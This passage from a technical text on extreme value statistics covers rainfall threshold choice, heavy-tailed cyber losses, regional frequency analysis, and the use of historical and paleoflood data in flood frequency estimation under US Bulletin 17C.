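Süveges and Davison doubted that Coles and Pericchi's model suited the data. Coles and Pericchi had set the threshold near the 96th percentile of daily rainfall and kept every excess, including those on successive days. Süveges and Davison limited the data to December through April and tested whether the gaps between very wet days followed the pattern that the theory implies. The model failed the test at thresholds below the 96th percentile. The best candidates were the 97th and 99th percentiles, each with a three-day gap to separate clusters, and the test results did not favor either.

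The estimated shape was 0.27 at the lower threshold and −0.03 at the higher one, each with a standard error of 0.14. Neither fit looked poor on the usual plots. Sampling error could produce a difference of about this size, yet the estimated return period was 600 years at the lower threshold and 30 million years at the higher one. The second figure is absurd, even though theory would normally favor the higher threshold.

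Süveges and Davison suggest that the record mixes several kinds of storm, such as convective storms, cold fronts and rain forced upward by mountains. Such a mixture can make a fit misleading. Suppose a common kind of storm exceeds a threshold ten times a year, with excesses that follow an exponential distribution of scale 15 mm, and a rare kind exceeds it once in ten years, with a scale of 40 mm and a shape of 0.5. In 40 years, about 14 common storms and one or two rare ones will pass the threshold by more than 50 mm, so a fit to those storms mostly describes the common kind. Rare storms produce an excess of 300 mm or more about once every 226 years, whereas common storms alone would produce one about once in 48 million years.

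In a 2012 follow-up, the same two statisticians modeled whole clusters of wet days and explained the record as a mixture of cluster types that varies with the season. They presented the disaster as a "dragon-king", which *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) defines as an extreme event that comes from a different population than smaller events because some mechanism amplified it. If the type already appears in the record, a model that separates the types can provide some information about its tail, though from even fewer storms. Extrapolation from smaller events gives no warning of a type that has not yet occurred.

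Clustering also affects the damage. The three days brought 820 mm in total, and a return period for the wettest day alone does not give the probability of such a sequence.

Adding the disaster to the data shortens all these return periods. Coles and Pericchi's two-season model then gives 70 years, and the fits by Süveges and Davison give 65 and 300. Belzile and Davison explain that such figures overstate the risk because a record event prompted the analysis, so the sample ends on an unusually bad day. They corrected for this by treating data collection as if it would stop at the first daily total above 282 mm. With the correction, the disaster's 410.4 mm was still significantly more (p = 0.02) than the median 50-year maximum, which half of all 50-year periods should exceed. Using only the data before the disaster, they had estimated that median at 148 mm, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247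 mm.

Insurers face the same sensitivity when they use these methods to set capital. Academics in Regensburg and Sydney found that extreme value theory may involve more model risk than traditional methods, according to the trade report *Extreme value theory has hidden risks, research finds*.

### Losses with infinite variance or an infinite mean

With December 1999 included, the lower-threshold fit had a shape ξ of 0.5, which implies an infinite variance. A generalized Pareto distribution has a finite variance only if ξ is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if ξ is below 1. Studies of heavy losses often report the tail index α, which is 1/ξ, so an index of 1 or less means an infinite mean.

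Rainfall seldom comes near that boundary, but losses from cyberattacks and other failures of information systems may cross it. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost in each data breach. With an index that low, doubling the period multiplies the total number of identities lost by about 2.7 instead of 2. They counted identities rather than financial losses, and the cost per identity can vary widely from one breach to another.

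Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, studied money as well as records, using three databases. The largest, from the data firm Advisen, covers 111,253 incidents, of which 5,789 since 2001 have a known financial loss. They estimated the tail index in two ways. One was Hill's estimator, which ranks the losses from largest to smallest and averages the logarithm of how far the k largest exceed the next one:

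estimated ξ = (1/k) × Σ ln(X_i / X_(k+1)), summed over i = 1 to k

The other method was a regression of the logarithm of each loss's rank on the logarithm of its size. In most cases the results implied an infinite mean and variance. The tail of malicious incidents was getting heavier over time, while that of incidents caused by negligence was stable or getting lighter.

Only about one in twenty Advisen incidents has a known cost, so the result depends partly on which losses become public. Eling and colleagues used the introduction of breach notification laws in US states to test for selection bias and found no strong evidence that it was serious. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found infinite-mean losses across business sectors, but *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyzed complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie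 and found a finite expected loss. The result also depends on the estimator, and *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) traces how that choice affects premiums.

A 250-year loss remains finite even when the mean is infinite, because it is a point on the curve and not an average. It does become extremely sensitive to the tail index. Suppose an insurer suffers one loss above $10 million a year on average, and that losses above that level follow a power law:

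| Tail index α | Shape ξ | 250-year loss | Average of all losses above the 250-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | $158 million | $316 million |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | $397 million | $1.2 billion |
| 1 | 1 | $2.5 billion | infinite |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | $27 billion | infinite |

If Maillart and Sornette's tail index range of 0.6 to 0.8 applied to financial losses, the 250-year loss would be between about $10 billion and $99 billion. Eling and colleagues found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades, and a rise in frequency has a larger effect when the tail is this heavy. Doubling the number of incidents raises the 250-year loss by 41% with a tail index of 2, but by 170% with an index of 0.7.

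Real losses are finite because there is only so much wealth to lose. An infinite mean signals that the average depends on the upper limit of losses, which the data do not show. An insurer can impose a limit by capping what each policy pays. With a tail index of 0.7 and losses starting at $10 million, the average payment per loss is $43 million under a cap of $100 million, $109 million under a cap of $1 billion and $241 million under a cap of $10 billion. With an index of 2, raising the cap from $100 million to $10 billion increases the average only from $19 million to about $20 million.

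Very heavy tails also undermine the pooling of risks. Far enough into the tail, the return-period loss of a pool of n independent, identical risks grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where α is the tail index. In a pool of ten, the loss per risk is about a third of a single risk's loss if α is 2, but 2.7 times as much if α is 0.7. Eling and colleagues argue that such tails limit the supply of cyber insurance, and they cite evidence that over 90% of cyber losses are uninsured.

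## Pooling records from many places

One gauge may supply only a tenth of the excesses needed to estimate the shape parameter precisely, but ten gauges could supply them all if their tails have the same shape and different storms caused their extremes. Hydrologists have pooled flood records since at least 1960. In *Regional Frequency Analysis*, Hosking and Wallis (1997) described a version of the method that the US National Weather Service has since used for its rainfall atlases.

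Thirty gauges with 40 years of records each provide 1,200 station-years of data. These provide less information than 1,200 years at one gauge would, because distributions at different places never match exactly and one storm often reaches several gauges.

### One growth curve for a region

Regional frequency analysis assumes that the sites in a region have the same distribution apart from a scale factor. The T-year level at site i is then

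Q_i(T) = μ_i × q(T)

Here μ_i is a typical value for the site, usually its average yearly maximum, and q(T) is a growth curve that applies to the whole region.

The analyst first checks the records for errors and for changes such as a relocated gauge, then groups the sites by physical characteristics that influence extremes, such as altitude, average rainfall or drainage area. The sites in a group need not be neighbors. Floods just below the junction of two rivers, for example, may follow a different distribution from floods on either branch. Hosking and Wallis advise against grouping sites because their records look alike. Doing so would group together gauges that happened to record a freak storm, and it would make any later test of their similarity circular.

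The analyst divides each record by its own average, fits one growth curve to the whole region, and multiplies that curve by each site's average. If the growth curve is 3.3 at 250 years, a gauge whose yearly maximum averages 80 mm has a 250-year level of 264 mm, and one that averages 50 mm has a level of 165 mm. Each gauge's own record is needed only for the average, which a few decades of data determine much better than the tail.

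### Fitting the curve with L-moments

Hosking and Wallis fit the growth curve with L-moments, which summarize a distribution by the average differences between ranked values in very small samples. The first three are:

- λ1 = the average value
- λ2 = 1/2 × the average of (larger − smaller) in samples of two
- λ3 = 1/3 × the average of (largest − 2 × middle + smallest) in samples of three

The ratio λ2/λ1, known as the L-CV, measures spread relative to the average. The L-skewness, λ3/λ2, measures how much further the high values extend than the low ones. For three yearly maxima of 60, 70 and 110 mm, the expression in brackets for λ3 is 110 − 140 + 60 = 30 mm, which is positive because the gap above the middle value is wider than the gap below it.

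Ordinary skewness cubes each value's distance from the average, so one huge flood can dominate it. Its maximum also depends on the sample size. In a sample of 20 it cannot exceed 4.47, even if the true skewness is 6.91, as in Hosking and Wallis's example of one common distribution. L-moments don't square or cube the data, so they are less sensitive to outliers and less biased in small samples.

The analyst calculates L-moment ratios at each site, averages them across the region with more weight on longer records, and chooses the curve that reproduces the averages. For a GEV distribution, if L-CV and L-skewness are both 0.25, the shape parameter is about 0.12 and the growth curve reaches 3.3 at the 250-year return period.

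Pooling does not correct the error from a badly chosen distribution. When Hosking and Wallis simulated data from a region with these values and fitted a pooled Gumbel distribution, their estimates of the 1,000-year level were 22% too low on average.

### Testing whether the sites agree

Even if all the sites share one growth curve, short records will give them different L-CVs by chance. Hosking and Wallis therefore compare the observed spread with the spread that chance alone would produce. They calculate V, the standard deviation of the sites' L-CVs, again giving longer records more weight. They then simulate 500 regions with the same record lengths and a single growth curve, and find the mean m and standard deviation s of V across them. The test statistic is

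H = (V − m)/s

They consider a region acceptably homogeneous if H is below 1 and definitely heterogeneous if it is above 2. For yearly precipitation at 19 sites in the North Cascades, V was 0.01044, m was 0.00948 and s was 0.00156, so H was 0.62.

This test is weakest at detecting differences in L-skewness, the feature that matters most for rare events. In one set of simulations, the sites had the same L-CV but widely differing L-skewness, so the 1,000-year growth factor was 2.6 times as high at one end of the region as at the other, yet the average H was only 0.51. Hosking and Wallis think such cases are rare, because sites with high L-skewness usually have a high L-CV too. Gauges that record the same storms also tend to have similar L-CVs, which can hide differences between sites.

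### How much accuracy pooling adds

Simulations show the size of the benefit because the true levels are known. Hosking and Wallis simulated regions of 15 sites with 30 years of data each and compared pooled fits with separate fits at each site. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) as a percentage of the true level:

| Simulated region | 100-year level, single site | 100-year level, pooled | 1,000-year level, single site | 1,000-year level, pooled |
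|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same growth curve, independent sites | 27% | 11% | 57% | 15% |
| Growth curves that differ moderately, independent sites | 27% | 16% | 57% | 23% |
| Same growth curve, typical correlation of 0.4 between sites | 27% | 15% | 57% | 24% |

In the second region, the 100-year growth factor was 48% higher at one end than at the other, and pooling still reduced the average error considerably. The remaining error is partly a bias, because the pooled curve is too steep for some sites and too flat for others. Longer records do little to correct this bias. Doubling record length from 30 to 60 years cut the pooled error in the 100-year level from 11% to 8% where the sites shared a growth curve, but only from 16% to 14% where they did not.

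Pooling fails when the sites are too dissimilar. In a region where L-CV and L-skewness both ranged from 0.125 to 0.375, the pooled error in the 100-year level reached 29%, above the 27% of the single-site fits in the table. The average H in that region was 7.2, so the test would normally detect the dissimilarity easily. As sites become more dissimilar, pooling worsens the estimates at individual sites before it worsens them on average across the region, so an insurer whose property is concentrated at an unusual site may do better with that site's own record.

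### Parameters that vary smoothly over space

Some places do not fit into any region. In July 1997 a storm flooded Fort Collins, Colorado, which lies where the Great Plains meet the Rocky Mountains. A team that later applied regional frequency analysis struggled to define a region that satisfactorily explained the city's rainfall.

Cooley, Nychka and Naveau (2005), in *Bayesian Spatial Modeling of Extreme Precipitation Return Levels*, used a hierarchical model instead of regions to pool data from 56 Colorado weather stations, 14 of which had less than 20 years of data. The first of the model's three layers describes daily rainfall above 1.1 cm at each station with a generalized Pareto distribution. The second models the logarithm of the scale parameter as a function of elevation plus a random deviation, which is more similar between stations that are closer together. The third contains the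 prior distributions for the strength of these relationships.

The second layer acts as an informative prior estimated from the other stations. The parameter estimates for a station with 54 years of data depend mostly on its own record, while those for a station with 16 years depend more on the records of similar stations. Cooley and colleagues measured similarity by elevation and average rainfall instead of geographic distance, so that records from one foothill town could help estimate the parameters for another far away. They estimated only two shape parameters, one for the mountains and one for the plains, because letting the shape vary continuously did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

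For Fort Collins, the model gave a 95% interval of 9.3 to 11.8 cm for the 100-year daily rainfall. The earlier regional analysis gave 12.4 or 12.9 cm, depending on the stations included. Both estimates are above the interval, which accounts for parameter uncertainty but assumes that the model's structure is right. The city's gauge recorded 15.7 cm on the day of the flood, roughly a 500-year amount under the model. In over 1,900 station-years of data, the model would predict about four such amounts across the study area, so the flood does not contradict it.

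*A Dimension-Reduced Multivariate Spatial Model for Extreme Events* (2025) builds on a model of this kind. Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin (2025), in *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall*, used pooling to estimate how extremes are changing. Including a trend adds parameters to a fit that is already unstable, and an earlier study of single stations on the Gulf Coast had found implausibly large differences between neighboring stations. Lu and colleagues pooled records from 181 stations and let the location and scale parameters vary with place and carbon dioxide concentration. They found increases in extreme rainfall throughout the area. However, their model assumes that all the stations share one shape parameter, and the estimated tails depend heavily on that assumption.

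In *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis*, White, Blanton and colleagues (2026) pooled records from 29 US tide gauges with past sea levels that a physical model had reconstructed at 100 coastal sites. They left out each gauge in turn and predicted its 100-year level from the remaining data. Including the simulated sites reduced the typical error by 35% compared with a spatial model of the gauges alone. The true 100-year levels are unknown, so the test compared the predictions with estimates from about 40 years of data at each gauge. The simulations cover the same years as the gauges, 1979 to 2021, so they fill gaps along the coast but add no new storms.

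### Shared weather and the effective number of sites

Suppose that the yearly values at N sites have the same variance σ² and that every pair of sites has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/N)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For estimating a mean, the N sites are therefore worth only

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 30 sites and a correlation of 0.3, this is 30/9.7, or about three. Forty years of data at all 30 sites then contain as much information about the mean as some 120 independent years, a tenth of the 1,200 station-years.

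Adding gauges hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3 sites, or 133 years, however many gauges the region has. Choosing sites that are further apart is more effective. If the average correlation were 0.1, 30 gauges would be equivalent to almost eight independent ones, or about 308 years.

Bocci, Caporali and Petrucci (2011), in *Statistical Methods for Understanding Hydrologic Change*, modeled shared weather directly in yearly maximum rainfall at 118 gauges in Italy's Arno basin. Their model includes a term for each year that raises or lowers the maxima at all gauges together. This term had a standard deviation of 7.75 mm. Given the other variation in the model, that implies a correlation of about 0.1 between gauges. With that correlation, 118 gauges estimate a mean about as precisely as nine independent gauges would.

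Hosking and Wallis conclude that no single effective number of independent sites works for every quantity. In a simulated region of 15 sites with a typical correlation of 0.4, they found that the sites were worth about four independent ones for estimating the 100-year level, whereas the formula for a mean gives 2.3.

### Dependence between extremes

Correlation between sites mostly reflects ordinary years, and two regions with the same correlation can behave very differently in extreme years. A more relevant measure is the chance that one site exceeds its own 250-year level in a year when another site exceeds its own. This chance would be 0.4% if the sites were independent.

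If two sites have a correlation of 0.3 and their values follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that one exceeds a very high level when the other does is about 3%, and it falls toward zero at still higher levels. If instead a single weather system gives both sites the same value in 30% of years, and they are independent in the other years, the correlation is still 0.3 but the chance stays near 30% however extreme the level. Hosking and Wallis mostly simulated dependence of the normal kind. In earlier work they had made extremes more strongly dependent than average values, and pooled estimates became less accurate. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell which kind of dependence suits a given dataset.

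How strongly records from nearby sites depend on each other varies by hazard. In Colorado, where most warm-season storms are small and local, Cooley and colleagues found little dependence between yearly maxima at stations within 24 km of each other and detected none at greater distances. They did not test the daily excesses that their model uses. Storm surges affect much longer stretches of coast. When White and colleagues resampled the years in their data, the errors in fitted parameters at two sites had a correlation of about 0.6 if the sites were within 50 km of each other and about 0.2 if they were 200 to 500 km apart.

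Insurers also need to know how many places one storm damages, because a portfolio's 250-year loss depends on it. Growth curves and maps of return levels don't provide this information because they describe each place separately.

### One event at many sites

Strong dependence between extremes at different sites can make a large pooled record overstate or understate the risk. Suppose 30 gauges each have 40 years of records, and one storm takes all of them above their true 250-year levels. If no gauge exceeds its level at any other time, the pooled record contains 30 exceedances in 1,200 station-years, which suggests a return period of 40 years instead of 250.

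If no such storm occurs, the pooled record contains no exceedances. The chance of this is 85% if the sites always pass the level together, the same as for a single gauge, but it would be only 0.8% if the sites were independent. An analyst who ignored the dependence would therefore conclude that the level was much rarer than 1 in 250.

In 1929 the Choctawhatchee River at Caryville, Florida, had a flood so large that the gauge fails a test meant to detect sites that do not belong with the rest of their region. The Flint River at Montezuma, Georgia, 150 miles away, also had its largest flood on record that year. Hosking and Wallis saw no clear reason to doubt the Caryville measurement, so leaving the gauge out would discard evidence about the tail. But treating the two floods as independent would probably count the same weather twice.

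## Historical documents and flood deposits

Even pooled gauge records go back only to when gauging began. Written accounts and the traces that floods leave on the landscape can extend a river's record by centuries or millennia, though they cover only large floods and give their size less precisely. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), known to hydrologists as Bulletin 17C, sets out how US federal agencies should combine this evidence with gauge data. Some catastrophe modelers also use older floods. According to JBA Risk Management's *Extending the record*, the firm's UK flood model includes a range of historical floods, which help to validate the model and stress-test insurers' portfolios.

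### Three kinds of flood data

A stream gauge records the height of the water. Hydrologists convert that height into discharge, the volume of water passing each second, using a rating curve, which they draw by plotting direct measurements of discharge against height. Most direct measurements are accurate to about 5%. Debris and danger usually prevent crews from measuring the largest floods, so hydrologists estimate those discharges by extending the rating curve or by calculating them from high-water marks and the shape of the channel. These estimates can be wrong by more than 25%, and in steep streams by more than 100%.

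Historical evidence includes newspapers, agency files and high-water marks that people made on buildings or rocks. These sources often give the date of the flood. To find the discharge, a hydrologist surveys the height of the mark relative to the gauge and reads the flow from a later rating curve, or runs a hydraulic model of the channel. Some accounts only rank floods. The US Geological Survey (USGS) gives the example of a statement that an 1880 flood was the largest since 1869, which sets an upper limit on the floods in the years between.

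Geological evidence can go back much further than written records. Floodwater drops sand and silt where it slows in sheltered spots, and the height of these slackwater deposits gives a minimum for the height the flood reached. Radiocarbon dating of plant remains in the layers gives an approximate age. Floods also scar trees, and the growth rings around a scar can date the flood to within a year. Researchers then use a hydraulic model to calculate the discharge needed to reach the deposit or scar. *Holocene Thermal Maximum paleofloods improve flood frequency analyses* reconstructs six extreme floods on the lower Tennessee River over the past 5,900 years, using deposits in a rock shelter and on a terrace.

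A terrace with no sign of flooding also puts an upper limit on the size of past floods. If its soil has developed undisturbed for a known time, no flood large enough to erode or bury it can have occurred in that time. Along the North Platte River in Wyoming, terraces show that no flood has exceeded 45,000 cubic feet per second (ft³/s) in 7,000 years. The largest flood in the gauge record there is about 20,000 ft³/s.

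### Perception thresholds and the likelihood

Older evidence omits most floods, so the analyst has to work out which ones it would have recorded. The perception threshold for a given year is the smallest flood that would have left evidence an investigator could find today. It depends on who lived beside the river, what they built and which deposits survived, but not on which floods occurred. The threshold is usually higher for earlier years.

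If the threshold is right, the absence of a record for a year means that the year's largest flood was below it. Such years are censored data, and they enter the likelihood alongside the floods of known size. Let F(x) be the probability that a year's largest flood is no more than x, and f(x) the corresponding density. For n years of history with a threshold S and k known floods above it, the likelihood is

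L = ∏ f(q_t) × ∏ f(y_i) × F(S)^(n − k)

The first product covers the gauged yearly peaks q_t, and the second covers the k older floods y_i. The last factor is the probability that the other n − k years all stayed below the threshold. If an older flood's discharge is known only to lie between a and b, then F(b) − F(a) replaces f(y_i). If different periods have different thresholds, each period has its own factors.

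Sometimes an analyst knows only how many floods passed the threshold. The last two parts of the likelihood then become a binomial probability:

C(n, k) × [1 − F(S)]^k × F(S)^(n − k)

*A comprehensive uncertainty framework for historical flood frequency analysis* (Lucas, Lang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for the Rhône at Beaucaire, in southern France. Documents list 13 extreme floods there in the 316 years from 1500 to 1815, and the threshold is about 9,000 cubic meters per second (m³/s). Taken alone, this count is most probable if floods exceed the threshold once every 24 years on average.

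### The force of non-exceedance

Suppose a model gives some flood level a return period of 100 years, but a terrace shows that no flood has passed that level for 1,000 years. If the model is right, the chance of this is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. For a level with a claimed return period of 250 years, the chance is 1.8%. At 95% confidence, 1,000 years without an exceedance excludes any return period shorter than about 334 years. On the North Platte, 7,000 years without a flood above 45,000 ft³/s likewise excludes return periods shorter than about 2,300 years for that flow.

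These calculations assume that any flood that covered the terrace would certainly have left a trace. If there is a 5% chance that floods could have covered the terrace without visibly disturbing it, the chance of finding it undisturbed is at least about 5%, no matter how many floods covered it. The strength of the evidence therefore depends more on the geologist's judgment of the surface than on the exact number of years.

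### The Expected Moments Algorithm

Bulletin 17C does not maximize the likelihood. It keeps the older federal practice of fitting a curve by its moments (the mean, standard deviation and skew) and extends that practice to censored data. Let X be the base-10 logarithm of a year's peak discharge. The Bulletin assumes that X follows a Pearson type III distribution, which means that the discharge itself follows a log-Pearson III distribution. The density of X is

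f(x) = [(x − c)/b]^(a − 1) × exp[−(x − c)/b] / [|b| Γ(a)]

where Γ is the gamma function. If X has mean μ, standard deviation σ and skew γ, the parameters are a = 4/γ², b = σγ/2 and c = μ − 2σ/γ. The T-year flood Q_T is given by

log₁₀ Q_T = μ + σK

where the factor K depends on the skew and the return period. At zero skew X is normally distributed, and K for the 100-year flood is 2.33. A positive skew makes the upper tail longer, and a negative one implies an upper limit.

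The algorithm finds the three moments as follows:

1. Assign each year a perception threshold and a range for its peak discharge. The range has no width for a measured flood. For a year without a record, it runs from zero to the threshold.
2. Test for unusually small peaks and treat them as known only to lie below a cutoff. On a logarithmic scale, a few nearly dry years can bend the upper end of the curve, although they hold no information about the size of large floods.
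3. Calculate the mean, standard deviation and skew from the floods of known size, as if they formed a complete sample.
4. Convert these moments into the parameters a, b and c.
5. For each year with only a range, use the current curve to calculate the expected values of X, (X − μ)² and (X − μ)³, given that X lies in the range.
6. Recalculate the moments from all the years, using expected values wherever there is no measurement. Analysts normally also average in a regional skew here, which is a form of pooling.
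7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the moments stop changing, then calculate confidence intervals.

### The American River with and without older data

One of the Bulletin's examples is the American River at Fair Oaks, California, where large floods in 1986 and 1997 raised concern about Folsom Dam. The discharges approximate what the river would have carried if dams had not regulated it. Geologists examined sediments at 14 sites in the basin and obtained 38 radiocarbon ages, among other evidence. The dates of the earliest floods are approximate.

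| Years | Perception threshold | Known floods |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1301 | 599,000 ft³/s | One, around 650, of 600,000–850,000 ft³/s |
| 1302–1847 | 399,000 ft³/s | Three, around 1437, 1574 and 1711, each of 400,000–550,000 ft³/s |
| 1848–1904 | 261,000 ft³/s | One, in 1862, of 262,000–300,000 ft³/s |
| 1905–2000 | None in 77 years, 150,000 ft³/s in the other 19 | 77 measured peaks, up to 298,000 ft³/s |

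The 77 measured peaks have a mean logarithm of 4.667, a standard deviation of 0.391 and a skew of 0.06. In a distribution with those values, a year whose peak is known only to be below 150,000 ft³/s has an expected logarithm of 4.593, or about 39,000 ft³/s. Adding the 19 such years since 1905 lowers the mean to 4.652 and the standard deviation to 0.381 after one pass through the algorithm, and further passes change them very little.

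The table below compares fits to three sets of data. The last row gives the Bulletin's results, except for the 250-year flood, which is interpolated. The other two rows give approximate results from applying the same method to less data.

| Data used | 100-year flood | 250-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 77 measured peaks | 390,000 ft³/s | 530,000 ft³/s | 810,000 ft³/s |
| All years from 1905 to 2000 | 350,000 ft³/s | 470,000 ft³/s | 690,000 ft³/s |
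| All years from 1 to 2000 | 320,000 ft³/s | 410,000 ft³/s | 580,000 ft³/s |

More than half of the drop in the 100-year flood estimate comes from accounting for the recent years without measurements. The measured peaks include the great flood of 1997 but not the ten years before it, when no flood exceeded 150,000 ft³/s. The rest of the drop comes from the documents and sediments. The curve fitted to the 77 measured peaks implies about five floods above 399,000 ft³/s between 1302 and 1847, when the deposits show three, and three or four above 599,000 ft³/s in the preceding 1,301 years, when they show one. Chance could explain both shortfalls, so the older evidence adjusts the gauge-based curve without contradicting it.

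The gain in precision is larger. The Bulletin's 95% interval for the 100-year flood is 269,000 to 365,000 ft³/s with all the data, while a standard large-sample approximation gives about 230,000 to 670,000 ft³/s with the 77 peaks alone.

Older evidence can also raise an estimate. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, describes deposits left by Colorado River floods that were almost twice as large as any flood in the gauge record. Such floods had recurred far more often than engineers had assumed, and the US Bureau of Reclamation included them in its hazard assessments for dams.

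### Tests of the algorithm and of the added data

The previous federal guidelines, Bulletin 17B of 1982, gave extra weight to the ordinary gauged floods to represent the unrecorded years of the historical period. This method could not use a flood known only to exceed some level or to lie within a range. England, Jarrett and Salas (2003), in *Data-based comparisons of moments estimators using historical and paleoflood data*, collected records from 36 sites in the United States, Argentina, Britain and China. They compared the two methods at 25 sites, where the new algorithm fitted the data at least as well as the old method. The other 11 sites had several thresholds or floods of unknown size, which only the new algorithm could handle. The log-Pearson III curve fitted adequately at most sites. But a good fit to past floods does not show that a method predicts future ones, and the true 250-year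 flood at these sites is unknown.

Simulations avoid that problem because the analyst chooses the true curve. In *Comparisons of two moments‐based estimators that utilize historical and paleoflood data* (2003), England, Salas and Jarrett found that adding older data to simulated gauge records significantly reduced error and bias. The expected moments algorithm had the greatest advantage over the older method in several cases, including floods with return periods of 500 years or more. The older method wasted information when the historical period exceeded 200 years. In *Confidence intervals for expected moments algorithm flood quantile estimates* (2001), Cohn, Lane and Stedinger tested the algorithm's intervals on simulated sites with 25 to 100 years of gauging and 50 to 150 years of added history. They judged the intervals inexact but acceptable for most purposes.

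Lucas and colleagues measured the benefit on the Rhône, where daily measurements began in 1816 and provide an unusually long record of 205 years. Adding the 13 floods from 1500 to 1815, with a realistic allowance for uncertainty about the threshold and the start of the period, narrowed the intervals for the 100-year and 1,000-year floods by about 15%. This is a small gain for three more centuries, but the gauge record was already long and the analysis used only the number of older floods.

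They also tested a more typical situation by pretending that measurements had begun in 1970. For 1816 to 1969, they kept only the fact that ten floods had exceeded 9,000 m³/s. When the threshold was known exactly, adding this count to the 51 years of measurements clearly narrowed the intervals. Adding the approximate discharge of each flood reduced the standard deviation of the 1,000-year estimate by another 25%.

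### Uncertain discharges and changing channels

Converting an old water level into a discharge requires knowing the shape of the channel when the flood passed. Rivers scour and refill their beds, sometimes during the flood itself, and England and colleagues identify ignoring these changes as the most important source of large errors in discharges calculated from high-water marks. On the Bulletin's curve for the American River, floods of 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 ft³/s have return periods of about 80, 225 and 535 years, so a 25% error in the discharge of a 400,000 ft³/s flood changes its estimated return period by a factor of more than two.

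Investigators can reduce this problem by choosing reaches where the channel has been stable and by entering the discharge as a range. Where the evidence is poor, they can draw a weaker conclusion. On the Arkansas River near Pueblo, Colorado, the channel was wide and showed no clear layers from large floods, so geologists did not estimate individual prehistoric floods. They used soil pits, two radiocarbon ages and a hydraulic model to conclude only that no flood had exceeded 130,000 to 150,000 ft³/s in about 840 years. *Historical and paleoflood analyses for probabilistic flood-hazard assessments* (Harden, Ryberg and colleagues, 2021) provides guidelines for assessing such uncertainties and reviewing paleoflood studies.

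Older flood data look less informative once their errors are accounted for. Neppel, Renard and colleagues (2010), in *Flood frequency analysis using historical data*, included both random errors and errors in the rating curve, and found that this can widen the confidence intervals. Errors in gauge data should also be accounted for. On the Rhône, the uncertainty in yearly peaks has fallen from about 30% in the nineteenth century to 5% since 1967.

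### Wrongly set thresholds

If the analyst sets the threshold too low, some floods will have exceeded it without leaving a record, and the analyst will wrongly count those years as having no flood above it. If floods exceed a level ten times in 1,000 years but only five leave a trace, the level's return period will appear to be 200 years instead of 100. Population, flood defenses and record-keeping change over time, so a threshold that suits 1800 may be too low for 1500.

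Lucas and colleagues dealt with this by treating the threshold as unknown and giving it a prior distribution. In the test with 51 years of measurements, they gave it a standard deviation of 2,000 m³/s around 9,000 m³/s, and almost all the benefit of the historical floods disappeared. Uncertainty of several centuries about when the historical period began had much less effect. Estimating the threshold more precisely is therefore likely to help more than finding the exact start of the record.

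Starting the record period at the first known flood makes floods look too frequent, because it leaves out the quiet years before that flood. One correction moves the start back by the average interval between floods above the threshold. In the Rhône documents, the first flood was in 1529 and the average interval is about 18 years, so the corrected period starts in 1511.

The Rhône study also found a possible sign that some floods are missing from the record. Floods above the threshold occurred once every 24 years before 1816 and once every 15 years afterward, and the model's estimate of the threshold was somewhat above 9,000 m³/s. Chance could easily explain the difference in rates. But the documents classify floods by damage, and five of the 14 floods since 1816 that they class as extreme had estimated discharges below 9,000 m³/s. A fixed discharge threshold therefore only roughly describes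 what the chroniclers recorded.

### A changing climate

The likelihood assumes that floods in the year 650 and floods next year follow the same distribution. Bulletin 17C makes the same assumption. It recommends parameters that vary over time where there is enough scientific evidence to estimate the change, but it does not evaluate methods for doing so.

Lucas and colleagues checked the assumption and found no significant trend or sudden shift in the Rhône's yearly peaks since 1816. The timing of large floods since 1500 was also consistent with a constant rate, even though the rate was two-thirds higher after 1816 than before, so these checks can miss substantial changes.

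On the American River, flood estimates depend on the period of record used. The five largest gauged floods all occurred from 1956 onward. If the timing of floods since 1905 were random, the chance of this would be about 2%, although picking 1956 after seeing the data exaggerates how unusual it is. Using the long record corrects for the cluster if it was a coincidence, but makes the estimate too low if the climate has shifted. The flood of 1862 was about as large as that of 1997, so the river could produce such floods before the cluster began, but this is not enough to establish whether they have become more frequent.

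Older data are still useful when the climate is changing, because they show how a river has behaved under a wider range of conditions than the gauge record covers. An insurer can test a model of past climates against them, then adjust the model for present conditions. A terrace that stayed dry for 7,000 years provides strong evidence about floods in that period, but it could still flood in a warmer climate.

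### The choice of curve

A longer record reduces sampling uncertainty, but the analyst still has to choose a curve. At Pueblo, snowmelt causes most yearly peaks, but rainstorms cause the largest ones. The Bulletin's curve for the site fits most floods well but not the largest, which reached 80,000 to 103,000 ft³/s in June 1921. The 1921 flood has a return period of about 1,600 years on the fitted curve but about 270 years based on its rank in the extended record. The 840 years without a flood above 150,000 ft³/s lower the upper end of the curve.

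In *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments*, Roop-Eckart, Sharma and colleagues (2021) fitted six curves to 81 years of gauge data, three historical floods and the paleoflood limit at Pueblo. They allowed for errors in the discharges and the age of the limit. A mixture of two GEV distributions fitted best, even after a penalty for its seven parameters, but it too underestimated the 1921 flood.

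Roop-Eckart and colleagues then calculated how often a flood would overtop Pueblo Dam, since the revised estimate of the largest physically reasonable flood exceeds what the dam can pass. The log-Pearson III curve gave return periods between 119,000 and 663,000 years, depending on how the flood's flow rises and falls over time. The mixture gave 25,000 to 44,000 years. Federal safety rules require a return period of at least 131,000 to 376,000 years, depending on how many people a failure would kill, so whether the dam meets the rules could depend on the choice of curve. They offer these figures as an illustration, not as a safety assessment.

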